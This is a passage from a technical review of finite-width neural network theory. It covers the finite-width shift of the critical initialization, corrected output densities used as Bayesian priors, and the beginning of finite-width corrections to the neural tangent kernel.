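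$$\Delta_j=\sigma\big(z_j(x_1)\big)\sigma\big(z_j(x_2)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(z_j(x_1)\big)\sigma\big(z_j(x_2)\big)\big],$$

with a factor $C_W/n$ and a sum over the neuron j. A blob stands for the average of everything attached to it.

The fourth cumulant has two pairs, so its diagrams contain two fluctuations, $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$. The diagrams with j = k give the created term in the recursion for V. Those with j ≠ k, where a fourth cumulant of layer ℓ must connect the two neurons, give the inherited term.

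The sixth cumulant involves three fluctuations. They can all belong to one neuron, or to two neurons connected by a fourth cumulant. They can also belong to three different neurons, connected by either a sixth cumulant or two fourth cumulants. All four cases are of order 1/n². For one input to a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the first three cases give the three terms in the third cumulant of Σ. The case with two fourth cumulants contributes nothing because it contains G″, which is zero for ReLU.

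Whenever a diagram carries a cumulant up from the layer below, the same piece appears once for each pair of outer lines. For a single input this piece is χ, so one layer multiplies a small change in the cumulant of order 2k by $\chi^k$, generalizing the factor χ² for V. With several inputs, χ becomes a linear map from changes in one layer's covariances to changes in the next layer's. If this map is the identity, the cumulants of all orders grow as powers of depth rather than exponentially. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* verifies, to leading order in 1/n, that $\chi=\chi_\perp=1$ at the fixed point of K is sufficient for this with ReLU-like activations and with those, like tanh, whose fixed point is K* = 0.

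This condition is stricter than $\chi_\perp=1$. On the critical line for tanh, only the starting point satisfies it. Elsewhere on the line, χ is below 1, and V approaches a constant equal to the created term divided by 1 − χ². The excess kurtosis is therefore about 2L/n only at the starting point, and it levels off when the bias variance is positive.

For ReLU networks without biases, $C_W$ doesn't affect the relative departure from a Gaussian. Changing it rescales V and K² by the same factor, so the excess kurtosis is 15L/n to first order at any weight variance. Critical initialization keeps the signals at a usable size but doesn't make their distribution more Gaussian.

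### Does finite width move the critical point?

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, addressed this question with a field theory that covers both recurrent and feedforward networks. They computed the correlation between signals at two depths, averaged over random networks, to first order in the depth-to-width ratio L/n. Finite width changed the number of layers over which the correlation persists, but they found no shift in the weight variance at which that number diverges. They advise skepticism about this result because their expansion breaks down at that variance.

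Terin (2025), in *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields*, also found no shift at the order considered. The paper uses an effective model built around a local symmetry rather than one derived from a particular architecture. In simulations of networks with 40 hidden layers of width 200 and no biases, the threshold was close to the infinite-width value for both tanh and ReLU.

Other simulations did show an effect of width. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, followed small differences through 100,000 layers of tanh networks with bias variance 0.09. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average change per layer in the logarithm of the difference's size. For small widths the exponent was negative at every weight variance, so these networks had no critical point. At larger widths it crossed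 zero close to the infinite-width critical weight variance, $C_W=1.95$.

Tamai and colleagues also averaged over 10,000 networks at this critical value, with widths from 50 to 400. They tracked the decorrelation ε, which is 1 minus the correlation between the signals of two inputs. Its average decayed faster than at infinite width, and they described the decay by

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\ell}=-\frac{\mu}{n}\,\varepsilon-\kappa\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \kappa=\tfrac12\,C_W K^*\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma''(u)^2\big].$$

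The κ term, with κ = 0.23, is already present at infinite width, where it makes ε fall as 1/(κℓ) in deep critical networks. The value μ = 0.66 comes from fitting the equation to simulations, not from theory.

### The logarithm of the distance as a random walk

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates how the distance changes in a single network. At finite width, the exact average P is replaced by an average over n neurons:

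$$\ln\frac{D^{(\ell+1)}}{D^{(\ell)}}=\ln C_W+\ln\Big[\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma'(z_j)^2\,\eta_j^2\Big],\qquad \eta_j=\frac{\delta_j}{\sqrt{D^{(\ell)}}} .$$

D in this equation is the variance of the differences given the layer before, so each $\eta_j$ is Gaussian with unit variance. Each layer adds a random step to ln D, which therefore performs a random walk. To find the average step, write the bracket as its mean times 1 + ε, where ε is now a small random error with mean zero. Expanding the logarithm gives $\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+\varepsilon)]\approx-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, so the fluctuations lower the average step. With $P_4=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^4]$, the variance of ε is $(3P_4/P^2-1)/n$. The average step, or drift, has the form

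$$\text{drift}=\ln\chi_\perp+\frac an .$$

For a linear network, a = −1. For ReLU, P and P₄ are both ½, so a = −5/2. Hanin and Nica's log-normal law gives the same drift, −5/(2n) per layer, for the output variance.

For tanh, a has further terms because the slopes depend on the size of the signal, which also fluctuates. In terms of the recursions for V and the shift S, Caesar's formula is

$$a=-\frac12\Big(\frac{3P_4}{P^2}-1\Big)+(\ln P)'\,S+\tfrac12(\ln P)''\,V+2K^*(\ln P)'\,R,$$

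where primes on ln P are derivatives with respect to K, and V and S take the constant values they reach in deep networks. The last term accounts for chance alignment between the difference $\delta_j$ and the signal $z_j$. R is n times the mean squared correlation between them:

$$R=\frac{C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2\sigma'(u)^2]}{K^*P\,(1-\chi^2/\chi_\perp)} .$$

At bias variance 0.05, a is −1.68. In simulations at widths 64 and 256, the drift agreed with the formula to within 2% for K* between 0.02 and 1. The formula requires n(1 − χ) to be much larger than 1, so it fails when the signal takes too many layers to settle. At n = 16 and K* = 0.02, n(1 − χ) is 0.6, and the measured a is −0.64, while the formula gives −1.02.

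One can check the drift for another smooth activation without generating weight matrices. Given the current layer, the pairs $(z_j,\delta_j)$ in the next layer are independent draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose variances and covariance are averages over the current layer. One computes these averages, draws $n$ new pairs, rescales the differences $\delta_j$ to keep them small, and repeats. For tanh, averaging $\ln(D^{(\ell+1)}/D^{(\ell)})$ over a million layers at $n = 100$ gives an estimate of $a$ with a standard error of about 0.02.

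### Typical networks and averages

The distance in a typical network stays steady when the drift is zero, so $\chi_\perp$ must equal $e^{-a/n}$. Since a is negative, this is slightly above 1. For ReLU the typical critical weight variance is $2e^{5/(2n)}$, or 2.05 at n = 100. For tanh at a fixed bias variance, the shift is

$$\Delta C_W=\frac{-a}{n\;\partial\ln\chi_\perp/\partial C_W},$$

which is about 7.9/n at bias variance 0.05. The coefficient is much larger than −a because raising $C_W$ also raises K*. More neurons then reach the flat part of tanh, which offsets most of the increase in $\chi_\perp$.

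The average over networks behaves differently. In an example from Caesar, each layer multiplies D by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the mean of D stays at its starting value. But a typical network has about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and each pair multiplies D by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 layers, the typical D is about 0.61 of its starting value, while a few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the mean from falling. Making both factors 0.5% larger would keep the typical D steady, but the mean would grow by about 65% over 100 layers.

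If the walk's variance grows by b/n per layer, the mean distance grows at a rate of approximately $\ln\chi_\perp+(a+b/2)/n$. b is 2 for linear networks and 5 for ReLU networks. In both cases a + b/2 is zero, so the mean has the same critical point as at infinite width. For tanh at bias variance 0.05, b is 3.99 and a + b/2 is 0.32, so the mean distance grows at the infinite-width critical point, and keeping it steady requires a smaller weight variance. This estimate is rough because rare networks dominate the mean, but in simulations with n of at least 64, the growth rate was always positive, between 0.1/n and 0.8/n.

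The table gives the critical values of $C_W$ for n = 100. The tanh value for the average uses the rough estimate.

| Activation | Infinite width | Typical network | Average over networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no biases | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| ReLU, no biases | 2 | 2.05 | 2 |
| tanh, bias variance 0.05 | 1.76 | 1.84 | about 1.75 |

Caesar argues that this difference resolves the dispute, since the field theories compute averages while the simulations follow single networks. Another reason the field theories found no shift is that, to first order, a shift looks like an ordinary finite-width correction. Moving the critical point by an amount of order 1/n multiplies a signal at depth ℓ by $e^{c\ell/n}$, where c is a constant. To first order, this is 1 + cℓ/n. The shift can be recognized only at depths comparable to n, where a first-order expansion is no longer enough.

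The fitted rate μ comes from an average of ε over networks whose inputs need not be close together, so it does not equal −a. At the bias variance Tamai and colleagues used, −a is above 1.7, while μ is 0.66.

Grosvenor and Jefferson cite an unexplained result from an earlier experiment on networks of width 784 with bias variance 0.05, where the critical weight variance appeared to be 1.55 instead of 1.76. At that width, the formula for a typical network gives an upward shift of only 0.01. The shift for the average is downward but even smaller, so width alone does not seem to account for the gap.

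The linear formula for the shift fails when the bias variance is small, because $\chi_\perp$ barely changes with $C_W$ near the start of the tanh line. Without biases, the shift is of order $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $1/n$. The typical critical value of $C_W$ is then 1.13 at $n = 256$ and 1.31 at $n = 64$, compared with 1 at infinite width.

### The effect on gradients

Gradients follow the same random walk. Backpropagation multiplies a gradient by the transpose of the matrix product that carries a small difference between inputs forward. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch randomly oriented vectors by amounts with the same distribution. This holds at any width, so the weight variance that keeps typical distances steady also keeps typical gradient sizes steady.

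Caesar measured the effect in tanh networks with n = 64 and bias variance 0.05. At the infinite-width critical value, $C_W=1.76$, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its value at the output. At the corrected value of 1.88, this ratio was 0.83. Gradients of an actual classification loss on handwritten digits gave almost the same medians, 0.08 and 0.81.

The correction shifts the median but does not reduce the variation between networks. At the infinite-width critical value, a quarter of the networks had a ratio below 0.015, a quarter had a ratio above 0.43, and the mean was 1.6. In the ReLU example with L = n = 100, increasing $C_W$ from 2 to 2.05 raises the median output variance from 8% of K to about K. The mean rises to about 12K, and one standard deviation of the log variance still corresponds to a factor of about 9.

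One way to test this explanation is to use random rotations, multiplied by a constant, as the weight matrices. They scale the length of every vector by the same constant, so only the activation function can make distances fluctuate. For tanh at bias variance 0.05, the theory then gives a = −0.51 instead of −1.68, and the measured shift was about four times smaller than with Gaussian weights. The measured values are 13 to 18% below this theory's predictions, and Caesar has not identified why. Independent weights from another distribution, such as a uniform one, would also change a for tanh, by an amount not yet calculated.

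### The effect on training

Caesar turned the theory into an initialization rule, Crinit. The rule sets K* based on the network's depth, initializes the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at K* instead of settling there over several layers, and applies the 1/n correction to the weight variance.

Crinit's choice of K* is based on an experiment that passed 128 pairs of inputs, some much more similar than others, through the same tanh network. At infinite width, a critical network turns a decorrelation $\varepsilon_0$ into $\varepsilon_0/(1+\kappa\varepsilon_0L)$, so when κL is large, pairs with different similarities end up almost equally similar. In the experiment, the information about the original similarities stayed constant along the critical line until κL reached about 2, and then fell. Crinit uses the largest K* that keeps κL within this bound, which is 0.31 for 32 hidden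 layers and 0.14 for 96.

The tests used networks of width 64 without residual connections or normalization layers, which rescale signals during training. For each rule, a hundred networks trained for two passes through MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives mean test accuracy for tanh with Gaussian weights. Parentheses show the standard error in the last digits.

| Initialization | L = 32 | L = 96 |
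|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rule ($C_W=1$, no biases) | 0.9438(5) | 0.713(21) |
| LeCun's rule with a 1/n correction | 0.9448(5) | 0.744(19) |
| Crinit without the 1/n correction | 0.9513(4) | 0.893(10) |
| Crinit | 0.9517(4) | 0.903(6) |

Nearly all the gain at 96 layers comes from the choice of K* and the first layer, which together raise accuracy from 0.713 to 0.893. The 1/n correction adds 0.009, with a standard error of 0.012. Correcting LeCun's rule adds 0.031, which is also within the error.

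The correction measurably affects training speed. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with a thousand networks per initialization rule, accuracy was the same to within 0.0002, but the corrected networks needed 4.3% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. At width 32, where the correction is twice as large, they needed 11% fewer. With 96 layers of width 32, both versions trained poorly, with accuracies of 0.660(13) with the correction and 0.684(15) without it.

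For ReLU networks of width 64 and 32 layers, raising $C_W$ from 2 to 2.08 improved accuracy from 0.910 to 0.920. The scale of the input matters about as much, since the corrected networks scored only 0.911 when the inputs were rescaled. At 96 layers, accuracy was about 0.49 with or without the correction. Changing the weight variance cannot stop a deep ReLU network from making all inputs look alike. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.74 for negative inputs slows this down, and with Crinit's other settings it averaged 0.925, excluding the 21 of 100 networks that diverged.

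Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The best values for tanh were on either side of 1.31, the typical critical value at n = 64 without biases, and not near 1. This is consistent with the theory, but a larger weight variance also makes the network more nonlinear, which could explain the result too.

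## Writing down the output distribution and using it as a prior

To first order in 1/n, K, V and S determine the distribution of a network's outputs. An explicit density is more useful than a list of cumulants because it gives the probability of any event and can serve as a prior in Bayesian inference. The two forms of the density in use agree to first order but fail in different places.

### A Gaussian times a polynomial

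For one input and one output, the random variance Σ gives a short derivation. Given Σ, the output z has the Gaussian density $\varphi_\Sigma(z)$ with variance Σ, so its density over random networks is $\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\Sigma(z)]$. A Gaussian density satisfies $\partial\varphi_\Sigma/\partial\Sigma=\tfrac12\,\partial^2\varphi_\Sigma/\partial z^2$. Expanding in Σ around K and averaging therefore gives

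$$p(z)\approx\varphi_K(z)+\frac{S}{2n}\,\varphi_K''(z)+\frac{V}{8n}\,\varphi_K''''(z).$$

Every derivative of a Gaussian is the same Gaussian times a polynomial, known as a Hermite polynomial. With $x=z/\sqrt K$, the density becomes

$$p(z)\approx\varphi_K(z)\Big[1+\frac{S}{2nK}(x^2-1)+\frac{V}{8nK^2}(x^4-6x^2+3)\Big].$$

Statisticians call this an Edgeworth expansion. Nica and Ortmann replace K with the actual mean variance, which removes the term with S, and call the result a para-Gaussian distribution.

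In the ReLU example with n = 100 and L = 8, S is zero and V is 40K² to first order, so the coefficient V/(8nK²) is 0.05. The corrected density is 15% higher than the Gaussian at zero, 30% lower at 1.7 standard deviations, and higher again beyond 2.3. The table gives the share of random networks whose output is more than a given distance from zero. The last column treats Σ as log-normal with its exact variance, which closely approximates the real network.

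| Distance from zero | Gaussian | Corrected density | Log-normal Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.07% | 0.92% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | 0.08% | 0.17% |

The correction removes most of the Gaussian's error within three standard deviations of the mean. Beyond that, it underestimates the probability, because a Gaussian times a fixed polynomial still falls off much faster than the true density.

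For a single input, Nica and Ortmann use the exact excess kurtosis, 1.43, instead of the first-order value of 1.20. This raises the predicted share of outputs beyond three standard deviations to 1.22%, which is further from the true value. The exact V includes contributions of order 1/n² and higher, but the density lacks the sixth- and eighth-degree polynomials that belong with them.

### Where this density turns negative

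The polynomial $x^4-6x^2+3$ has its minimum, −6, at $x=\pm\sqrt3$. The lowest value of the bracket is therefore

$$1-\frac{6V}{8nK^2}=1-\frac{\text{excess kurtosis}}{4}.$$

At L = 8 this is 0.70, or 0.64 with the exact kurtosis, so the density for one output is positive everywhere. The density turns negative only when the excess kurtosis exceeds 4. At n = 100, the exact value first exceeds 4 at 18 hidden layers. With 20 layers, the density is negative between 1.39 and 2.02 standard deviations on either side of zero, although real networks often produce outputs there.

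A function with negative values still integrates to 1 and still has the variance and fourth moment used to construct it. We can use it to average smooth functions, but it assigns negative probabilities to some intervals, and we cannot draw samples from it. The negative values also show that the omitted terms are large. A density that is positive everywhere can still be inaccurate, as the last row of the table shows.

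The trouble starts earlier with several outputs. For m outputs at the same input, let r² be the sum of their squares in units of K. When S is zero, the correction factor is

$$1+\frac{V}{8nK^2}\Big[r^4-2(m+2)\,r^2+m(m+2)\Big],$$

and its lowest value is $1-(m+2)V/(4nK^2)$. A network that classifies digits has ten outputs. At n = 100 and L = 8 the lowest value is then −0.20, and the density is negative for r² between 10 and 14. The Gaussian puts 27% of its probability in that shell, so the first-order density fails where outputs are most likely to fall. With ten outputs it stays positive for at most six hidden layers.

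For two outputs x and y at the same input, in units of their standard deviation, the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities is approximately

$$1+\frac{V}{4nK^2}\,(x^2-1)(y^2-1).$$

At n = 100 and L = 8, both outputs lie near two standard deviations 1.9 times as often as they would if they were independent. One output lies near zero while the other lies near two standard deviations 0.7 times as often as under independence.

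### The exponential form

Yaida writes the density as the exponential of a quadratic and a quartic term. For one input and one output with S = 0, it is

$$p(z)\propto\exp\Big[-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{V}{8nK^2}\,(x^4-6x^2)\Big].$$

Expanding the exponential to first order in 1/n recovers the polynomial form, and the missing constant 3 comes from normalization. With several inputs and outputs, the quadratic term contains the inverse of the kernel matrix, and the quartic term contains $\widehat V$. Physicists write the distribution of an interacting field this way. The exponential form is convenient for Bayes' rule because dividing one density by another only requires subtracting exponents.

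This density is never negative, but its integral is infinite. V is n times a variance, so it is positive for any network with a hidden layer and a nonconstant activation, and the quartic term eventually outweighs the quadratic one. The exponential stops falling and starts to rise at

$$x^2=3+\frac{2nK^2}{V}.$$

For one hidden ReLU layer of width 100, this is 6.6 standard deviations, far enough out that one can simply cut the density off there. With eight layers it is 2.8 standard deviations, and about 1% of networks have larger outputs. The formula then gives the same density at four standard deviations as at zero. The expansion of the logarithm in 1/n holds for a fixed z as n grows, but the omitted terms matter once x² is comparable to nK²/V. The exponential is therefore a compact way to write the first-order correction, and calculations should expand the part of the exponent proportional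 to 1/n.

### How large the error is

A common measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For one output, the fourth-order term gives its leading value:

$$d_{TV}\approx0.058\times\text{excess kurtosis}.$$

For ReLU this is 0.875 L/n. With n = 100, the Gaussian's largest error in the probability of any event is about 0.9 percentage points after one hidden layer and about 7 after eight. In both cases, the error is largest for the event that the output lies either within 0.74 standard deviations of zero or more than 2.33 away from it.

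Rigorous bounds confirm the 1/n scaling. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) proves that for one input and one output, the output distribution's distance from the Gaussian is at most a constant times 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible. For several inputs, the paper proves only a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, in a weaker distance, and conjectures 1/n. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) proves a rate of 1/n in total variation for any finite set of inputs and shows that this rate is also optimal.

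Nica and Ortmann proved that adding the fourth cumulant improves the rate to 1/n² for any fixed number of inputs and outputs. Their proof follows the same steps as the derivation from $\varphi_\Sigma$. The term linear in $\Sigma - \mathbb{E}[\Sigma]$ averages to zero, the quadratic term gives the fourth cumulant, and the cubic term is of order 1/n².

Celli (2026) extended the expansion to arbitrary order in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*. Keeping Hermite polynomials up to degree $4m - 2$ gives an error of at most order $n^{-m}$, with a matching lower bound when the expansion is centred on the actual mean covariance. The hidden weights may be non-Gaussian, provided that the biases and output weights are Gaussian and the activation function has a bounded slope.

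All these bounds hold at fixed depth, and those for several inputs also require an invertible kernel matrix in every layer. The constants depend on depth but not on n, so the theorems do not determine how wide a particular network must be.

Adding higher-order terms does not always improve the fit at moderate width. Celli compared several expansions with simulated ReLU networks that had one hidden layer of width 20, 500 or 4,500. At small width, the fourth- and sixth-degree corrections mostly did better than the Gaussian, but adding the eighth-degree polynomial made the fit worse, which Celli attributes to that polynomial's strong oscillations.

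The poor result may also come from an error in the eighth-degree coefficient. The printed coefficient falls only as 1/n, but it should be the fourth moment of Σ − K divided by 384K⁴, which is about 25/(128n²) for this network. At width 20, the printed value is more than fifty times too large. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against using the higher-order terms.

### Checking the density by simulation

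One can test either density for a particular architecture as follows.

1. Fix an input, compute K from the recursion, and divide all outputs by $\sqrt K$.
2. Draw N independent networks and record one output from each. Several outputs of one network are not independent samples, because they share Σ.
3. Count the outputs in bins of width 0.1, and compute how much probability each formula assigns to the same bins.
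4. Add up the absolute differences over all bins and halve the sum. This is a binned version of the total variation distance.
5. Compare the result with the distance that sampling noise alone would produce, about $2.8/\sqrt N$ for bins of this width.

Sampling a million networks gives a noise level of 0.003, low enough to detect the Gaussian's error of 0.009 after one hidden ReLU layer of width 100. The corrected density has a smaller error, so testing it takes more samples. Nica and Ortmann used 2²⁴ samples, about 17 million, at each of depths 2, 4 and 8 with n = 100, which lowered the noise to 0.0007. The corrected density matched the simulated outputs better than the Gaussian did.

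A more efficient way to estimate the true density is to record Σ from each network's last hidden layer, instead of an output, and average the Gaussian densities $\varphi_\Sigma(z)$ over the networks. This removes the noise from sampling the last layer of weights and needs no bins.

Yaida's test with a million networks gives a rough limit on where the first-order density is accurate. At the smallest widths where the prediction held, the first-order excess kurtosis is 0.90 for linear networks and 0.75 for ReLU networks. These values are close, although the widths differ by a factor of three. If the limit is about 0.8 more generally, the density is accurate for a ReLU network of width 100 with up to five hidden layers.

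For two inputs, Nica and Ortmann computed the ratio of the joint density to its Gaussian limit in a linear network with four hidden layers of width 32. They did this once from the corrected formula and once from four million samples. The two ratios agreed closely near the centre and differed by about 0.1 further out, with the largest differences in the tails, as with one output.

### From prior to posterior

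In Bayesian inference one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and conditions it on data to obtain the posterior. Random weights define a prior over the functions a network can compute. At infinite width this prior is a Gaussian process, and the posterior has a closed form. Let y be the vector of training targets, $K_{RR}$ the kernel matrix of the training inputs, and $K_{*R}$ the row of kernel values between a test input and the training inputs. If the outputs must match the targets exactly, the posterior mean at the test input is

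$$\bar f_{GP}=K_{*R}\,K_{RR}^{-1}\,y .$$

If the targets contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, one adds $\sigma^2$ to the diagonal of $K_{RR}$.

Yaida computed the first-order correction to this mean from the exponential density. His formula has many terms, but the random covariance Σ shows where they come from. Given Σ, the outputs are Gaussian, so the prediction is $\Sigma_{*R}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}y$. The posterior mean averages this prediction over Σ and gives more weight to values of Σ that make the observed targets more likely:

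$$\bar f=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\,|\,\Sigma)\;\Sigma_{*R}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\,y\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\,|\,\Sigma)\big]}.$$

Expanding in Σ − K produces three kinds of correction. The shift S changes the kernel in the Gaussian formula. The average of $\Sigma_{*R}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}$ differs from its value at the mean covariance, which gives a term linear in y. The weights $p(y|\Sigma)$ contribute another linear term and, because they depend on the squares of the targets, a term cubic in y. The cubic term makes the finite-width prediction a nonlinear function of the training targets.

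With one training example, the whole calculation fits on a line. Take $K_{11}=1$ and S = 0, with target y at input $x_1$ and a test input $x_2$. Then

$$\bar f(x_2)=K_{12}\,y+\frac{1}{2n}\Big[V_{(12)(11)}-K_{12}V_{(11)(11)}\Big]\,(y^3-3y).$$

For two orthogonal inputs of equal length and one hidden ReLU layer, $K_{12}$ is 1/π, $V_{(12)(11)}$ is 3/π and $V_{(11)(11)}$ is 5, so the correction is −(y³ − 3y)/(πn). At n = 100, the correction raises the prediction from 0.318 to 0.325 for a target of y = 1, and lowers it from 0.955 to 0.898 for y = 3. A target three standard deviations from zero is evidence that the network has an unusually large $\Sigma_{11}$. In such networks $\Sigma_{12}$ is also larger, but by a smaller proportion, so the target at $x_1$ is less informative about the output at $x_2$.

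All the outputs of a network share Σ, so at finite width, unlike at infinite width, the targets for one output affect the predictions for the others. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process depends only on the inputs, but at finite width the posterior variance also depends on the squares of the targets.

Some work cited by Celli uses Student's t distribution as the prior instead. This is also a Gaussian with a random variance, and its density is positive and has a finite integral. With nine degrees of freedom, its excess kurtosis is 1.20, the first-order value for the ReLU example with eight layers. It puts 0.8% of outputs beyond three standard deviations and 0.14% beyond four. Both figures are closer to the log-normal values than those from the corrected density.

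The standard Student's t process multiplies the whole kernel $\Sigma$ by one random number. This number cancels from $\Sigma_{*R}\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}$, so without observation noise the posterior mean is the same as for the Gaussian process. The finite-width correction to the mean comes from changes in the relative sizes of $\Sigma$'s entries, which this prior leaves out.

### Why the mean does not change in linear networks

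Yaida found that for deep linear networks without biases, the first-order correction to the posterior mean vanishes. The one-example formula gives the same result, since substituting $V_{(12)(11)}=2LK_{12}$ and $V_{(11)(11)}=2L$ makes the bracket zero. When the outputs must match the targets exactly, a symmetry argument also rules out corrections at higher orders in 1/n, although Yaida expected one to appear.

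Any test input is the sum of a linear combination of the training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. Because the network is a linear function, the training targets determine its output on the first part. Reversing the sign of the first-layer weights along the second part reverses the network's output on that part but leaves the prior and the training outputs unchanged, so the average output on that part is zero. The posterior mean is therefore the same at every width and equals the Gaussian process prediction.

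The posterior variance still depends on width, because large targets are evidence of large weights. When the targets are noisy, they don't determine the outputs on the training inputs, so the argument no longer applies to the mean either.

### A test with a quadratic activation

Yaida applied a finite-width correction to a network with one hidden layer, σ(z) = z², weight variance $C_W=1/3$ and no biases. He used the corrected posterior mean to compute predictions for the 10,000 MNIST test images, averaging over ten random selections of training images for each training-set size. With small training sets, accuracy peaked at a finite width. Yaida interprets this as regularization, with finite width reducing overfitting.

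All the accuracies in this test come from the first-order formula, without training or sampling any finite network, so they do not show that real networks of that width would gain as much. The formula is also least reliable at small widths, where it predicts the largest changes. The excess kurtosis for this activation is 32/n, or 0.8 at n = 40.

The baseline is also weak. The Gaussian process has no noise term, which is usually added to prevent overfitting, so it fits every training target exactly. A tuned noise variance might give the same benefit at infinite width. Yaida calls for larger experiments.

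Theorems about the posterior give some support for using a corrected prior. Celli and Peccati proved that replacing the finite-width prior by its Gaussian limit changes the posterior by at most order $1/n$ in total variation. Celli improved this bound to order $n^{-m}$ by using the higher-order expansions as the prior. For targets with Gaussian noise, the approximate posterior is again a Gaussian times a polynomial.

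Both results assume that the likelihood, the probability of the targets given the outputs, is bounded and continuous, so they do not cover Yaida's case, where the outputs must match the targets exactly. Bayes' rule also divides by the average likelihood, which can be tiny for a large training set, so the constants in these bounds may be large.

### Networks trained with noisy gradients

Standard gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, but a modified version does. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, trained networks on the full dataset with a small learning rate η, a weight decay γ that pulls weights towards zero, and fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ at every step:

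$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\gamma w_t+\nabla\mathcal L(w_t)\big)+\sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_t .$$

As η goes to zero, the long-run distribution of the weights is proportional to $\exp[-(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w\|^2+\mathcal L)/T]$. If the loss $\mathcal L$ is the sum of squared errors, this is the Bayesian posterior for Gaussian weights of variance T/γ and targets with noise of variance T/2. The output averaged over a long run should then equal the posterior mean. In each layer, γ must be proportional to the width n of the layer below, so that the weight variance has the usual factor of 1/n.

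This argument assumes that training explores the posterior fully enough for averages over time to match averages over the distribution, a property called ergodicity. Naveh and colleagues do not prove that this holds. Their main evidence is the accuracy of the predictions. They also found that the outputs settle much faster than the weights, and the argument needs only the outputs to be ergodic.

They trained networks with one hidden layer to fit a quadratic function of points on a sphere, using too few examples to learn it fully. With enough data, any reasonable method would be close to the target, so agreement with the theory would be weak evidence for it. For ReLU and quadratic activations, the squared difference between the network and the Gaussian process fell as 1/n² at widths n above about 500, as expected from a correction of order 1/n. For the quadratic activation, including the correction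 reduced the squared difference by more than a factor of ten.

Below a width of about 100, the correction made the prediction worse. The quadratic network's excess kurtosis is only 0.32 at that width, well within the range where the prior density was accurate in Yaida's simulations. A good approximation to the prior therefore does not guarantee good predictions after conditioning on data. When the training set is as large as the width, a different expansion is needed.

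The size of the correction also depends on the amount of data. Naveh and colleagues calculated that it is small for very small training sets, grows as examples are added, and shrinks again for large ones. For large training sets, it depends on the target only through the Gaussian process's error, so it is zero if the infinite-width network already predicts perfectly.

### Does finite width improve predictions?

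For convolutional networks there is a specific reason why it might. Without pooling, their infinite-width kernel K is the same as that of a network with separate weights at each position in the image, so the Gaussian process gets no benefit from weight sharing. Naveh and colleagues showed that the fourth cumulants of the two networks differ, so the effect of weight sharing first appears in the correction of order 1/n.

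They tested this on CIFAR-10 with noisy gradient training, using a network with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no pooling. Finite networks had lower test error than the corresponding Gaussian process, and their outputs approached its predictions as the number of channels grew. Because the training was controlled, this is better evidence for an effect of width than comparisons in which the finite networks are also trained with large learning rates or early stopping.

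Earlier comparisons that Naveh and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, a finite convolutional network without pooling was about 17 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than its Gaussian process. In another, infinite width was better for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks without pooling, but worse for convolutional networks with global average pooling. The ranking for convolutional networks without pooling thus depended on the training procedure.

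The finite-width correction can move a prediction towards the true value or away from it, depending on the fourth cumulant and the data, so the theory does not imply that finite width generally improves predictions. Naveh and colleagues leave open which combinations of architecture and data benefit from finite width, and suggest studying simple models in which one can control both.

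## Correcting the neural tangent kernel at initialization

The distribution of the outputs describes a network before training. How the network starts to train depends on its NTK, which at finite width is random too. Write $\widehat\Theta$ for the kernel of one particular network and Θ for the frozen NTK. The two differ in three ways:

- The mean of $\widehat\Theta$ over random networks can differ from Θ by an amount of order 1/n.
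- $\widehat\Theta$ varies between networks with a variance of order 1/n, so a typical network deviates by about $n^{-1/2}$.
- $\widehat\Theta$ is correlated with the outputs, also at order 1/n.

### Why the kernel is random

For a network with several outputs, the NTK has an entry $\widehat\Theta_{ik}$ for each pair of outputs, the inner product of their parameter gradients. The same definition applies to the preactivations of any layer. Without biases, the chain rule gives

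$$\widehat\Theta^{(\ell+1)}_{ik}(x,x')=\delta_{ik}\,\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')+\sum_{j,j'}W_{ij}W_{kj'}\,\sigma'\big(z_j(x)\big)\,\sigma'\big(z_{j'}(x')\big)\,\widehat\Theta^{(\ell)}_{jj'}(x,x').$$

The newest layer of weights contributes exactly the random covariance Σ. The sum propagates the earlier layers' kernel through random weights and slopes. In the first layer, $\widehat\Theta_{jj'}=\delta_{jj'}K^{(1)}$ is deterministic, so randomness enters with the first hidden layer.

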